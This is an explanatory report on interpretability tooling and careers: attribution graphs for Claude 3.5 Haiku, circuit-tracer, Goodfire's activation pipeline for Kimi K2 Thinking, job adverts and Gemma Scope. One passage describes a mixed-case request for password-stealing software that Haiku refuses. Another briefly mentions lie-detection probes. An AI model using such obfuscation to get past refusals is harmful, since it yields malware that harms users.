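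The upfront engineering still saves time, because researchers can reuse one transcoder for every later prompt. The transcoder can also reveal mechanisms that nobody was looking for. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to write rhyming poems by choosing each rhyme when it reached the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the next line began. Taking the most likely word at each step, Haiku ended that line with "rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the start of the line, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". In a test on 25 other poems, inserting the features for a chosen word made Haiku end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The team found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems it examined, so Haiku may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder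 may lack the right features.

Both papers have the same 27 authors, compared with five for the study of GPT-2 small. Their credits list work on infrastructure, the interface and the case studies separately, and the authors thank the teams that trained Haiku and maintained the cluster. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graphs of little use until they had a good interactive interface, which they count among their most important contributions. Building it required knowledge of software and of how researchers read a circuit.

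### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs explain less than the earlier hand analysis in one respect. They freeze the attention patterns, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", but the graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. Researchers had worked out by hand in 2021 how induction heads find the right word, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result could count as a step backwards. A graph of the circuit that chooses between Mary and John in GPT-2 small would have a similar gap, because the circuit's S-inhibition heads steer the attention of other heads.

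The same problem affects multiple-choice questions, which DeepMind had studied in Chinchilla. When Haiku correctly answers "B" to a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to a feature for text following "(b)". It does not show how Haiku recognised 1945 as the right year. Investigating by hand, the team found three features that mark an answer as correct. Turning them on for option C made Haiku choose C. The team could only guess how these features influence attention.

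The method fails on other prompts because the transcoder has no suitable features. In one example, a user asks for password-stealing software in a scrambled mixture of capital and small letters, and Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the team could not trace what set off the refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default, which makes it hard to explain why a model did not do something.

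### Does the replacement work like the original?

The main objection to attribution graphs is that a transcoder learns to imitate the outputs of the MLPs, and it could produce those outputs through a different computation. Cross-layer transcoders are especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a model goes from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" in one layer and uses "Denmark" in a later one. A single Copenhagen feature that writes to both layers could produce the same outputs. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it needs one active feature instead of two, and the graph would then show one step where the model takes two.

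Ameisen and colleagues found signs of this on the Zagreb prompt. In the graph from separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this mutual strengthening. By the same reasoning, the arrow from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could be a real shortcut in Haiku or an artifact of the transcoder.

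To measure the problem, the team switched off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features in the original model with the graph's predictions. The rankings of actual and predicted effects had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In another test, the team made the same changes to the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, so more computing alone may not solve the problem.

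The team replies that they use graphs as a source of hypotheses and rely on experiments in the original model to confirm them. They also hope that training the transcoder on varied text, and requiring it to match every layer rather than only the final output, keeps it close to the real mechanism. Some of their predictions failed, although they say this was uncommon. For example, one graph implied that activating a feature for unfamiliar names would make Haiku decline to answer, but activating it did not have that effect.

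This is a good defence of the Texas step, which the team tested with five different replacements. It is a weaker defence of a complete graph, because the experiments cover only a few large groups of features, and even a pruned graph can have tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues likewise present their cases only as evidence that certain mechanisms exist. They call the method a stepping stone and expect something different to replace it.

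### circuit-tracer

Anthropic did not release Haiku's weights or its transcoder, so readers could explore the published graphs but could not make new ones. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced circuit-tracer, a free library that applies the method to open-weight models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in the Anthropic Fellows programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Hanna had earlier co-written the hand analysis of how GPT-2 small, when completing a sentence about a war, gives an end year later than the start year.

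The announcement describes work on two models, Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 billion). The Gemma graphs used transcoders from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had already trained and released. Johnny Lin and Curt Tigges of Decode Research led the work of adding the graphs to their website, Neuronpedia.

An outsider can type a prompt into the website and get a graph without training anything or writing code. They can read examples for each feature, label and group the features, and share the result. With the library, *circuit-tracer*, they can also set features to any value and see how the model's output changes. Together, these tools cover every step of the Dallas analysis after training the transcoder. Hanna and Piotrowski's release removed most of the engineering for the supported models, but users still had to interpret the graphs.

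Neuronpedia lists a two-part video course, *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. The course appeared alongside a joint post by several groups and version 0.2.0 of the library, which added support for cross-layer transcoders. The groups also released ready-made cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma, so users no longer had to rely on separate transcoders for each layer.

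Goodfire tested the method on the greater-than task from Hanna's earlier study. It could compare the results with an existing explanation only because researchers had already worked out the mechanism by hand. Goodfire concluded that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with only partial human guidance. But it also found hints that such transcoders may differ in how they represent a mechanism and divide it into parts, which fits the objection about faithfulness.

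By 2026, other groups were extending the tools. According to Neuronpedia, Hanna added support for TopK transcoders trained by a team at Meta, and Michael J. Kenney searched attribution graphs for recurring patterns of connections. OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group, contributed a version that also traces why attention heads attend where they do, which Anthropic's original graphs had left out.

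## Collecting activations from the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 Thinking

The first models that circuit-tracer supported had 1 and 2 billion parameters, so they fit easily on one GPU. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion. According to NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, it uses about 32 billion of them for each token, but a server still has to hold them all in memory. At 4 bits each, they take up around 500 gigabytes.

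Anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking's weights, so outsiders can collect its activations, which they couldn't do with Sonnet, GPT-4 or Haiku. They have to run the model fast enough to collect a useful amount of data. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described how the company saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens in a single night, then trained a sparse autoencoder on them. Goodfire sells interpretability work and ended the post with a hiring notice, so it had a commercial reason to present the engineering as difficult and successful.

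### Why an ordinary hook fails

Researchers usually save activations with a hook, a small function that receives the output of a chosen part of the model each time that part runs. This works well for GPT-2 small, but the research software that makes hooks easy to use is too slow for a very large model. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example speed for a simple set-up, processing 3 billion tokens would take 347 days.

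Companies that serve language models to many users run them on inference servers, programs designed to keep the GPUs busy. SGLang and vLLM are two of the leading open-source ones. They owe their speed to techniques that make hooks unreliable or slow:

- The server merges tokens from many unrelated requests into one long table, with one row per token. A hook receives the whole table, and nothing in it marks where one text ends and the next begins.
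- It cuts long prompts into chunks and processes them in separate passes, so the activations for one document arrive in several pieces.
- It splits the weights over several GPUs, eight in Goodfire's case. Depending on where the hook sits, each GPU has either an incomplete activation or a copy of the same one.
- It can record a sequence of GPU operations in advance, as a CUDA graph, and replay it without going back to the Python program. A hook written in Python does not run during the replay.

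Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested a simple way to collect activations: a vLLM plug-in that stops at every hook to copy them to the CPU. Even at one request per second, the first word of an answer took 10 to 15 times as long to appear.

### What Goodfire chose not to build

Goodfire modified its own copy (a fork) of SGLang because it judged that SGLang would need fewer changes than vLLM. Goodfire then avoided two of the four problems.

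Goodfire collected activations only from existing text. A model has to generate an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can read thousands of prompt tokens at once, which is much faster per token. An autoencoder needs activations on realistic text, but the model doesn't have to be generating that text when they are collected. Goodfire could therefore have the answers written beforehand and feed them back in as prompts. CUDA graphs mainly speed up generation, so the team left out support for them.

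Goodfire also had to choose where in the model to capture activations. Each of the eight GPUs holds an eighth of the weights and computes only part of what a layer adds to the residual stream. The GPUs then add their parts together, so all eight end up with the same total. Goodfire captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had summed the MLP's contribution, so the team needed only one GPU's copy and did not have to write code to assemble the pieces. This would not have worked for a study of individual neurons, whose values stay divided among the GPUs, but Anthropic and OpenAI had also used the residual stream for their largest dictionaries.

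### From the GPU to the disk

Each activation in Kimi K2 Thinking has 7,168 numbers. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second on one server with eight GPUs. At 2 bytes per number, that speed produces about 0.2 gigabytes of activations per second. The connection between a modern data-centre GPU and the CPU can carry tens of gigabytes per second, so the volume is manageable. The greater danger is that the GPUs will sit idle if the program waits for each copy to reach the CPU or the disk before continuing.

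Goodfire's pipeline lets the model carry on while other parts of the program move the data:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer, a reserved area of its own memory. This is very fast because the data stays on the GPU, and it frees the server to reuse the original memory. The program also adds a short record to a queue on the CPU, with the location of the copy, the requests it came from and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
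2. A separate thread on the CPU takes the next record, waits for the signal and moves the activations into pinned memory. The operating system may not move pinned memory around or swap it out to disk, so the GPU can transfer data straight into it while it continues to compute.
3. Another thread takes the activations from pinned memory, separates them by document, labels them, compresses them and writes them to disk.

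The buffers absorb short delays, such as a slow disk write. If the disk is slower than the model on average, they eventually fill up, and the program has to pause the model or throw data away.

Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland built a very similar pipeline, which has about 10,000 lines of code and also works with CUDA graphs. On models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, with seven hooks in every layer, it slowed processing by at most 6.8 per cent, compared with 34 to 60 per cent for ordinary hooks. But in a test that only processed prompts, as Goodfire did, recording at all 325 available points made the job take roughly seven to eight times as long, because the connection to the CPU could not keep up. Goodfire saved only one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, and saving all 61 would have produced about 2.6 petabytes for the same text.

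### Which token does an activation belong to?

Suppose the server can process eight tokens per pass and receives three documents, A with five tokens, B with six and C with four. It might arrange them like this:

| Pass | Rows in the table | Document | Tokens in that document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–5 | A | 1–5 |
| 1 | 6–8 | B | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1–3 | B | 4–6 |
| 2 | 4–7 | C | 1–4 |

Row 2 of the second pass is the fifth token of document B, because the first pass already covered three of B's tokens. The writing thread has to work out each row's document and position from the server's records of how it arranged the requests. Some of those records mean different things when the server is processing a prompt than when it is generating an answer, so the programmer has to know SGLang's internals well.

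If the program attached every activation to the following token, nothing would crash and the autoencoder would reach the same loss, because it trains only on the activations and not the text. The error would appear when someone tried to label the features from the passages that activate them most strongly. A feature for "rabbit" would seem to respond to whatever word comes after "rabbit". If the program mixed up whole documents, features would seem to fire at random, and the researchers might blame the autoencoder or conclude that the model has no clear concepts.

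Mistakes like this have happened in SGLang's built-in option for returning activations. In 2025 a user reported one in *[Bug] Hidden states is not correctly acquired for batched processing*. Four prompts should have returned one activation each, but the first returned one, the second returned three and the others returned none. Dutch-voyage tried to correct another mistake in *[FIX] fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025). SGLang saves its work on earlier prompts so that it can skip repeated text. Another user found that, even with the correction, a repeated prompt returned an activation for only one token. If many conversations in a dataset start with the same instructions, most of those conversations could be missing the activations for the instructions.

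Both errors changed the number of activations, so a simple count would reveal them. To catch a shift by one token, a researcher can run a few documents one at a time through slower, simpler software and compare the results. Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia did this on a larger scale for interp-engine, a free tool built on vLLM. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports comparing its outputs with those of other interpretability software on more than 50 models, and finding several incorrect outputs from the other programs.

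### Checking the figures

Goodfire's main figures are consistent with one another:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size before compression | 3 billion tokens × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes | 43 terabytes |
| Time on one machine | 3 billion ÷ 14,000 tokens per second | 59.5 hours |
| Time on ten machines | 59.5 ÷ 10 | 6 hours |
| Total GPU time | 59.5 hours × 8 GPUs | 476 GPU-hours |

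The company says the data takes up about 33 terabytes on disk after compression. That is 23 per cent less than the calculated 43 terabytes, a plausible reduction if the company stored the activations as 16-bit numbers. The data would still need shuffling before training, as Anthropic's did.

The comparisons with slower methods are less clear. Goodfire writes that the job would take over a year at 100 tokens per second, though the correct figure is 347 days. Elsewhere it says that a more naive approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week, which is about 500 tokens per second on each of the ten machines. Its own pipeline was therefore 140 times as fast by the first comparison and 28 times as fast by the second. Goodfire does not explain what the second method was.

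### What the run would cost to rent

Goodfire has not published what it paid. Goodfire engineer Mark Bissell said in Latent Space's podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* that the model runs on eight H100 GPUs. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* recommends at least eight H200s, which have more memory, to run the model at its full context length.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the H100 in mid-October, one based on actual rentals and one on advertised rates. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) gives the company's own price for the H200 and compares it with those of the largest cloud providers. If both types of GPU reach Goodfire's speed, the run would cost:

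| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of 476 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| H100, actual rentals | $2.74 | $1,300 |
| H100, advertised median | $3.53 | $1,700 |
| H200, Jarvislabs | $4.59 | $2,200 |
| H200, largest cloud providers | about $10 | $4,800 |

A university group, a small non-profit or an independent researcher with a modest grant could afford this. Renting one machine for two and a half days costs the same as renting ten for six hours, so they could use just one, which helps when GPUs are scarce. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs.

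The low price depends on fast software. At 100 tokens per second on one eight-GPU machine, the same job would take almost 67,000 GPU-hours and cost about $183,000 at the lowest price in the table, which might be too much for a group that could afford the faster run.

The estimate also excludes failed attempts, storage, generating the text and training the autoencoder. Three billion tokens was only a first pass, and OpenAI used 40 billion for its GPT-4 dictionary. Collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking for that many tokens would cost about $17,000. Even so, any of these runs would cost less than a few months of an experienced engineer's salary.

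Few academic groups could collect these activations on hardware they already own. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, used four GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each, far too little for Kimi K2 Thinking. They recorded activations from a 70-billion-parameter model at 21 tokens per second. At that rate, 3 billion tokens would take four and a half years, although they were saving every layer while the model wrote text, which is much slower than reading prompts.

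Newer models can also need more machines. Hyperstack (2026), a cloud company, ran Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 32 H100s at $64 an hour.

### How much of this is interpretability?

Most of the difficult code in Goodfire's pipeline would be familiar to an inference engineer who had never studied a model's features, since staging buffers, pinned memory and merging calculations across GPUs are all part of making inference fast. vLLM's developers also save activations, which they use to train small models that guess a large model's next few tokens. The large model then checks these guesses, which lets it write faster. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* describes how version 0.18 made saving activations a standard feature. Like Goodfire's fork, the feature saves them only for prompts, and its first version still made the server wait for each write to disk.

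Interpretability researchers can now reuse much of this work. The UK government has released a free plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, which can read and change the residual stream while the server runs. Its developers also call bookkeeping a core challenge. They used Kimi K2.5, another trillion-parameter model, to test three lie-detection probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. The full test of 371 samples took under four and a half minutes on four machines. A group repeating Goodfire's run in late 2026 could start from such tools instead of writing its own fork, but it would still have to check their output and make them run fast enough.

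Other decisions required knowledge of interpretability, such as which layer and texts to use and how many tokens a first autoencoder needed. The most useful shortcuts depended on both kinds of knowledge. An inference engineer might have spent weeks making the hooks work with CUDA graphs, and an interpretability researcher might not have known that a model needs much less compute to read text than to generate it.

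Saving the activations correctly does not guarantee good features. In the podcast, Bissell said that training a standard autoencoder was fairly routine by then and that much of the magic happened in labelling the features. He demonstrated a feature that made Kimi K2 write in Gen Z slang in both its reasoning and its answers while it continued to use its coding tools, but he called the demonstration hastily assembled and fragile. Goodfire's post gives no reconstruction error or share of dead features, so it is much better evidence that the harvesting worked than that the dictionary describes the model well.

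## What employers and training guides asked for from 2024 to 2026

Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking drew on knowledge of both inference servers and interpretability. Job adverts give some idea of which of these skills employers expected new staff to have already. Anthropic is the most useful employer to follow because its interpretability team held about a third of the field's full-time jobs in April 2024, and the company was still using the same job titles for its engineers and scientists in 2026.

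### Two years of one advert

In the April 2024 version of its job posting for *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic told applicants that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". It based this on "Towards Monosemanticity", published six months earlier. That was a bold conclusion to draw from a model with one layer and 512 neurons, and researchers still disputed the superposition hypothesis two years later. Anthropic also had a reason to describe the remaining problem as an engineering one, because it was trying to attract engineers.

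Applicants needed significant software engineering experience, familiarity with Python and an interest in learning more about interpretability. Experience with GPUs, transformers, large machine-learning systems or large-scale ETL (extract, transform, load) was a bonus. ETL means moving data from one system or format to another.

By June 2025, Anthropic had rewritten the advert to ask for 5–10+ years of software experience and some experience of empirical AI research. The duties, requirements and example projects were unchanged in January 2026, but by April Anthropic had rewritten the advert again and dropped the research requirement.

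| | April 2024 | June 2025 and January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software experience | "Significant" | 5–10+ years | 5–10+ years |
| AI research experience | Not mentioned | Some | Not required |
| Running experiments | A duty | A duty | Not listed |
| Developing new methods | A duty | Not listed | Not listed |
| Activation data | Collect and analyse it "at large scale" | Collect and shuffle petabytes | Collect and shuffle petabytes |
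| Salary | $280,000–520,000 | $315,000–560,000 | $315,000–560,000 |

A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, ten times what the team had to shuffle in June 2024. Attribution graphs may explain much of the increase, because the cross-layer transcoders used to build them need activations from every layer. For the 16 billion tokens used with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one layer's activations would take 131 terabytes if each consisted of 4,096 two-byte numbers, and eight layers' would exceed a petabyte.

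In the April 2026 version, Anthropic told engineers they did not need an interpretability background because the infrastructure resembled what any large language model needs. Training a dictionary "looks a lot like model pretraining", the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Both require stable training jobs on thousands of chips. The team also ran its own modified inference software so researchers could change activations while a model ran.

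OpenAI's work on GPT-4 only partly supports the comparison with pretraining. An engineer from a pretraining team would have known how to approach the problems Leo Gao faced, but could not simply have reused existing code.

Anthropic wrote that engineering and infrastructure had become a bottleneck as the research matured. It also said it wanted experienced engineers because the team's methods were now part of safety audits of its leading models, and those audits had deadlines. A tool failure that would set a researcher back a day during an experiment could delay the assessment of a new model during an audit.

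These changes made the job easier for some people to get. An engineer with ten years of experience in distributed systems and none in research would have met the stated requirements in April 2026 but not in January. A recent graduate with a good interpretability paper and little software experience would not have fit any version of the requirements well.

### How far to trust the adverts

The dates in the table show when a text was online, which can be long after it was written. In January 2026, Anthropic still described its March 2025 papers as its most recent work, in a paragraph with the same stray quotation mark as in June 2025. The unchanged requirements are therefore weak evidence that the team's needs had stayed the same.

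The change between April 2024 and June 2025 is also hard to date. A job board kept an undated version of the posting from some time after the Claude 3 Sonnet project. In that version, Anthropic told applicants that the Sonnet results had taken "a large engineering effort", including optimising sparse autoencoders across many GPUs. The emphasis on scale may therefore have come from what the team learned on that project.

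Employers describe the applicant they would like, who may differ from the person they hire. Anthropic, for example, encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every requirement. The example projects show the kind of work involved rather than unfinished tasks for a new employee, since all four versions list Garcon, a tool that the team had finished by 2021.

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that its interpretability team had hired ten people in 2023. Most of the team in 2023 had come from other fields, including physics, neuroscience and software engineering. With so few hires, the strengths of particular applicants could easily have mattered more than the wording of an advert.

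### Garcon

Garcon also shows that the team needed specialised software before it worked on dictionaries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described the tool in December 2021, almost two years before "Towards Monosemanticity".

At the time, researchers usually studied small models in a notebook and used hooks to read or change activations. This worked as long as the model fitted on one machine. Anthropic wanted to study its largest models in the same way, but their weights were spread over several machines, and a notebook running on one machine could not access the others.

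Garcon separates the notebook from the model:

1. The researcher starts a server by giving it a name and the location of a saved model. Garcon works out how many GPUs the model needs.
2. The researcher connects to the server from an ordinary notebook.
3. To study one part of the model, the researcher writes a short function and attaches it to a named point, such as the neurons in layer 4. The function can save the activation, change it or both.
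4. Garcon sends the function to the GPUs, which run the model together and apply the function when they reach that point.
5. The researcher fetches whatever the function saved.

Step 4 saves a lot of data transfer because the function runs where the activations are. Suppose a researcher wants to find, in a million tokens of text, the ten tokens that most strongly activate each of 10,000 neurons in a layer. Sending every activation back to the notebook would transfer 1,000,000 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or 20 gigabytes. A function on the server can instead keep a running list of the top ten for each neuron and return only the final 100,000 entries, less than a megabyte in total. Anthropic later used the same idea on a much larger scale to collect example passages for the millions of features in Sonnet.

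The team soon used Garcon for nearly all its interpretability work, including on models small enough to run in a notebook. Loading even a medium-sized model onto a GPU took a while, so the team kept servers running for the models it used most. Elhage and colleagues borrowed a measure from Julia programmers called "time to first plot", the time a researcher waits for the first result of a new experiment.

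Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on software Anthropic had already written for training models on many machines. A university group would have had to write much of that software too. Anthropic needed Garcon because its models were large, and dictionary learning later required pipelines for activation data and large training runs as well.

### Scientists who write code

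Anthropic's other main post on the team, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, has changed much less. In both the April 2024 and January 2026 versions of the job listing, the company asked for a strong record of scientific research in any field, some work on interpretability and familiarity with Python. Neither version mentions experience with clusters or distributed training.

In April 2024, Anthropic asked engineers for years of software experience and scientists for a research record, but it did not divide the work between them. The two adverts list the same four duties in a different order: building infrastructure, running experiments, developing methods and communicating results. Anthropic also wrote in both that it had no boundaries between engineering and research, and it told scientist applicants that "every team member writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results".

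The scientist advert online that month dated from the previous July, before "Towards Monosemanticity" came out. But Anthropic had since updated the engineer advert, and it described the same mix of work.

By January 2026, the duties listed for scientists and engineers no longer matched. Scientists still had the original four, including building infrastructure, and were now also expected to find and analyse new features and circuits. Engineers were still expected to run experiments, but no longer to develop methods or communicate results. In April 2026, running experiments was removed from their list too. Their job was now to build the systems that researchers used and to translate "research needs into engineering solutions".

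In August 2026, a job board listed a more specialised post at Anthropic, for an early member of a new infrastructure effort within the interpretability team. The person hired would make researchers' access to the company's leading models secure and private but still easy to use. Few people would have needed this in 2022, when much of the best-known work used GPT-2 small, which anyone could download.

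The engineering job had become more specialised, but the scientist's job still included engineering. The January 2026 scientist advert repeats the statement that every team member writes code, which fits Jack Lindsey's mixed role in the Sonnet project. A scientist who could not program would have been of little use in either year, but by April 2026 an engineer could apply without research experience.

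In April 2024, the top of Anthropic's pay range was $600,000 for scientists and $520,000 for engineers. By January 2026, the range for both was $315,000 to $560,000, so pay provides no evidence that Anthropic came to value engineers less than scientists.

Anthropic also employs engineers who build tools for all its research teams. In January 2026, it advertised a *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* role that paid up to $405,000 and required no machine-learning or research experience. The work included building visualisations of model behaviour and software to launch and monitor experiments. Anthropic was still asking interpretability engineers for research experience at that time, which suggests that it wanted them to do more than build good tools.

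By June 2025, Anthropic's adverts no longer included the sentence about having no boundaries between engineering and research, but this may be weak evidence of a split between the two roles. In November 2026, the company still told applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that engineers do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. According to the page, all of Anthropic's papers have engineers among their authors, often as first author. The company advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better in the interviews, so a job title there may partly reflect which interview someone is likely to pass.

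Even the team's managers did not need to be specialists in interpretability. In January 2026, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* required a background in machine learning or a related field, but listed experience of scaling engineering infrastructure and some familiarity with mechanistic interpretability as optional. The company had no vacancies for managers at the time but was hiring engineers and scientists.

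Google sought a *Research Scientist, Mechanistic Interpretability, Special Projects* who would "act as both a scientist and an engineer" and run experiments on distributed clusters, according to a June 2026 copy of the job listing. The duties included writing conference papers and testing features and circuits with steering and activation patching. Activation patching, the main method in the 2022 study of GPT-2 small, was still part of the work.

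Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team expected new hires to spend about half their time on new research and half on implementing existing methods, though this would vary. The company also needed interpretability skills in broader safety jobs. In July 2026, its job listing *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* described a team that uses interpretability, among other methods, to solve practical problems. The company preferred applicants with experience in training large models and in applied safety research.

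These adverts come from only two companies, both of which train some of the world's largest models. University groups and small non-profits may want quite different skills, especially if they mostly study models that fit on one GPU.

### What newcomers learn

Few people can practise on petabytes of activations before applying for a job. In April 2025, Anthropic published a short guide by Sam Zimmerman, "So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?", with separate advice for engineers and researchers.

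Zimmerman found that engineers often need to learn the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the difficulties of basic science. University researchers often have little experience with large, complicated codebases or fast research in teams. He advised these researchers to learn Python thoroughly and write clean code that runs reasonably fast. They could fix bugs or add tests in established open-source projects to get feedback from experienced developers.

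He therefore expected each group to learn part of the other's work. In January 2026, Anthropic linked to the guide in its advert for scientists but not in the one for engineers. By April, it told engineers that they needed no research experience, though they still had to be curious about the research.

People who teach themselves usually start with hand analysis. ARENA, a free programming course, has an exercise in which students build a transformer like GPT-2 from scratch. They can then use GPT-2 small to learn activation patching and probe training. They also need to know how to find the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or feature.

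One useful exercise is to make a model write more happily. The student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 small and averages the activations of each group at a middle layer. The difference between the averages is a direction v:

v = average(happy) − average(sad)

The student adds a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model writes:

h′ = h + c v

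Another language model then rates how happy the results are. The student has to try several values of c, because the model's behaviour depends heavily on it. The exercise teaches the student to read and change activations and to measure an effect. It needs no dictionary and only one GPU.

Dictionary learning takes up a smaller part of this training. A beginner should be able to write code that uses a trained sparse autoencoder but does not need to train one. The basics do not include clusters, sharding or shuffling activations.

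Someone who knows some Python and machine learning can cover this material in about a month of full-time study, or 200 hours. Spending the next two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each is a good way to learn how to explore a model and test an explanation. After that, a beginner can attempt real research in stages of one or two weeks and decide after each one whether to continue.

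This is enough preparation for independent research and often for a university group. Most company labs expect much stronger engineering skills, because their staff share a large codebase with hundreds of other researchers. Those skills take far longer than a month to learn and are difficult to learn alone.

Mentoring programmes prepare people for research more than for engineering. In MATS, which covers several areas of AI safety, participants typically work full-time on a paper for several months and meet an experienced researcher every week. Some people with no background in interpretability have published at a leading conference after a few months in the programme. Writing such a paper can give someone the interpretability experience Anthropic asks of its scientists, but not the years of software work it asks of its engineers.

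Anthropic's own fellowship is closer to a route into the company. In its April 2026 notice, Anthropic (2026) offered fellows four months of full-time research with a mentor, $3,850 a week in the United States and about $15,000 a month for computing. At $2.74 an hour, the rental price of an H100 that October, the computing budget would cover seven of these GPUs running continuously. That is generous for one person, but far fewer than the thousands of chips in the engineer advert online that same month.

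Fellows mainly use open-weight models and public services instead of Anthropic's internal systems, as Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski did when they built circuit-tracer. Fellows can therefore learn interpretability research without much practice with the company's infrastructure.

The programme also partly separated research from systems work. Interpretability was one of the research areas for AI safety fellows, and applicants with experience in empirical machine-learning research were a particularly good fit. A separate group worked on systems and performance, for which Anthropic sought experience with large distributed systems. Its fellows might build infrastructure for other fellows whose research needed a lot of it. Anthropic expected the groups' skills to overlap considerably and considered applicants for every group by default.

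More than 80 per cent of the Anthropic fellows in one early cohort produced papers, and between 25 and 50 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time job offers from the company. These figures cover fellows in all subjects, so the rates for interpretability could be higher or lower. Applicants do not need previous experience, but they must be fluent in Python and already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Anthropic sponsors visas for permanent staff but not for fellows, which excludes many people who could do the research.

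## Working without a large cluster

Few people who want to do interpretability research have a computing budget close to an Anthropic fellow's, but they can still do some dictionary learning work. They can download an existing dictionary or, with a GPU or two, train a small one. But nobody can examine the internals of a closed model such as Claude without its developer's permission.

### Dictionaries to download

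A researcher can find a steering direction by subtracting one average from another, but training sparse autoencoders for a whole model takes far more computing and storage. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in *Gemma Scope* (2024) that these requirements limited research outside industry. Their team at Google DeepMind therefore trained a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models, and published the weights under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

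The collection covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. It also covers a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 if versions with different numbers of active features are counted separately.

Training the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders took more than 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3, which was about 3.1 × 10²³ operations in total. Twenty per cent of that would take about 44,000 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, or $120,000 at the lowest rental price of October 2026. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute at about 15 per cent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B, which is roughly the same amount.

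Storage was an even bigger obstacle for outsiders. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The drives also had to be fast. With 131,000 features, one training step used 4,096 activations and took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. Each Gemma 2 9B activation has 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes, so the chips needed 1.3 gigabytes of new data every second. The team set up servers that read each piece of data once and passed it to several training jobs.

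Shuffling activations had taken Anthropic a lot of work. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them only within groups of about a million, because they suspected that a complete shuffle would not improve the results much, though they had not tested this systematically. If they were right, a group with modest hardware could skip the complete shuffle too.

In December 2025, the company released a second collection, for Gemma 3. The figures for it come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) and from the technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*:

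| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered in full | 2 and 9 billion parameters | 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
| Chat versions | Three layers of one model | Every layer of every model |
| Dictionaries | Over 2,000 | About 7,500 in the sets for every layer, plus others |
| Activations stored | About 22 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

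The figure of 7,500 is calculated from 12 sparse autoencoders and 8 transcoders per layer, 188 layers across the five Gemma 3 models, and a base and a chat version of each model.

For the chat versions, the team further trained the base models' dictionaries on conversations with answers generated by Gemma. Anthropic had trained its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet without such conversations.

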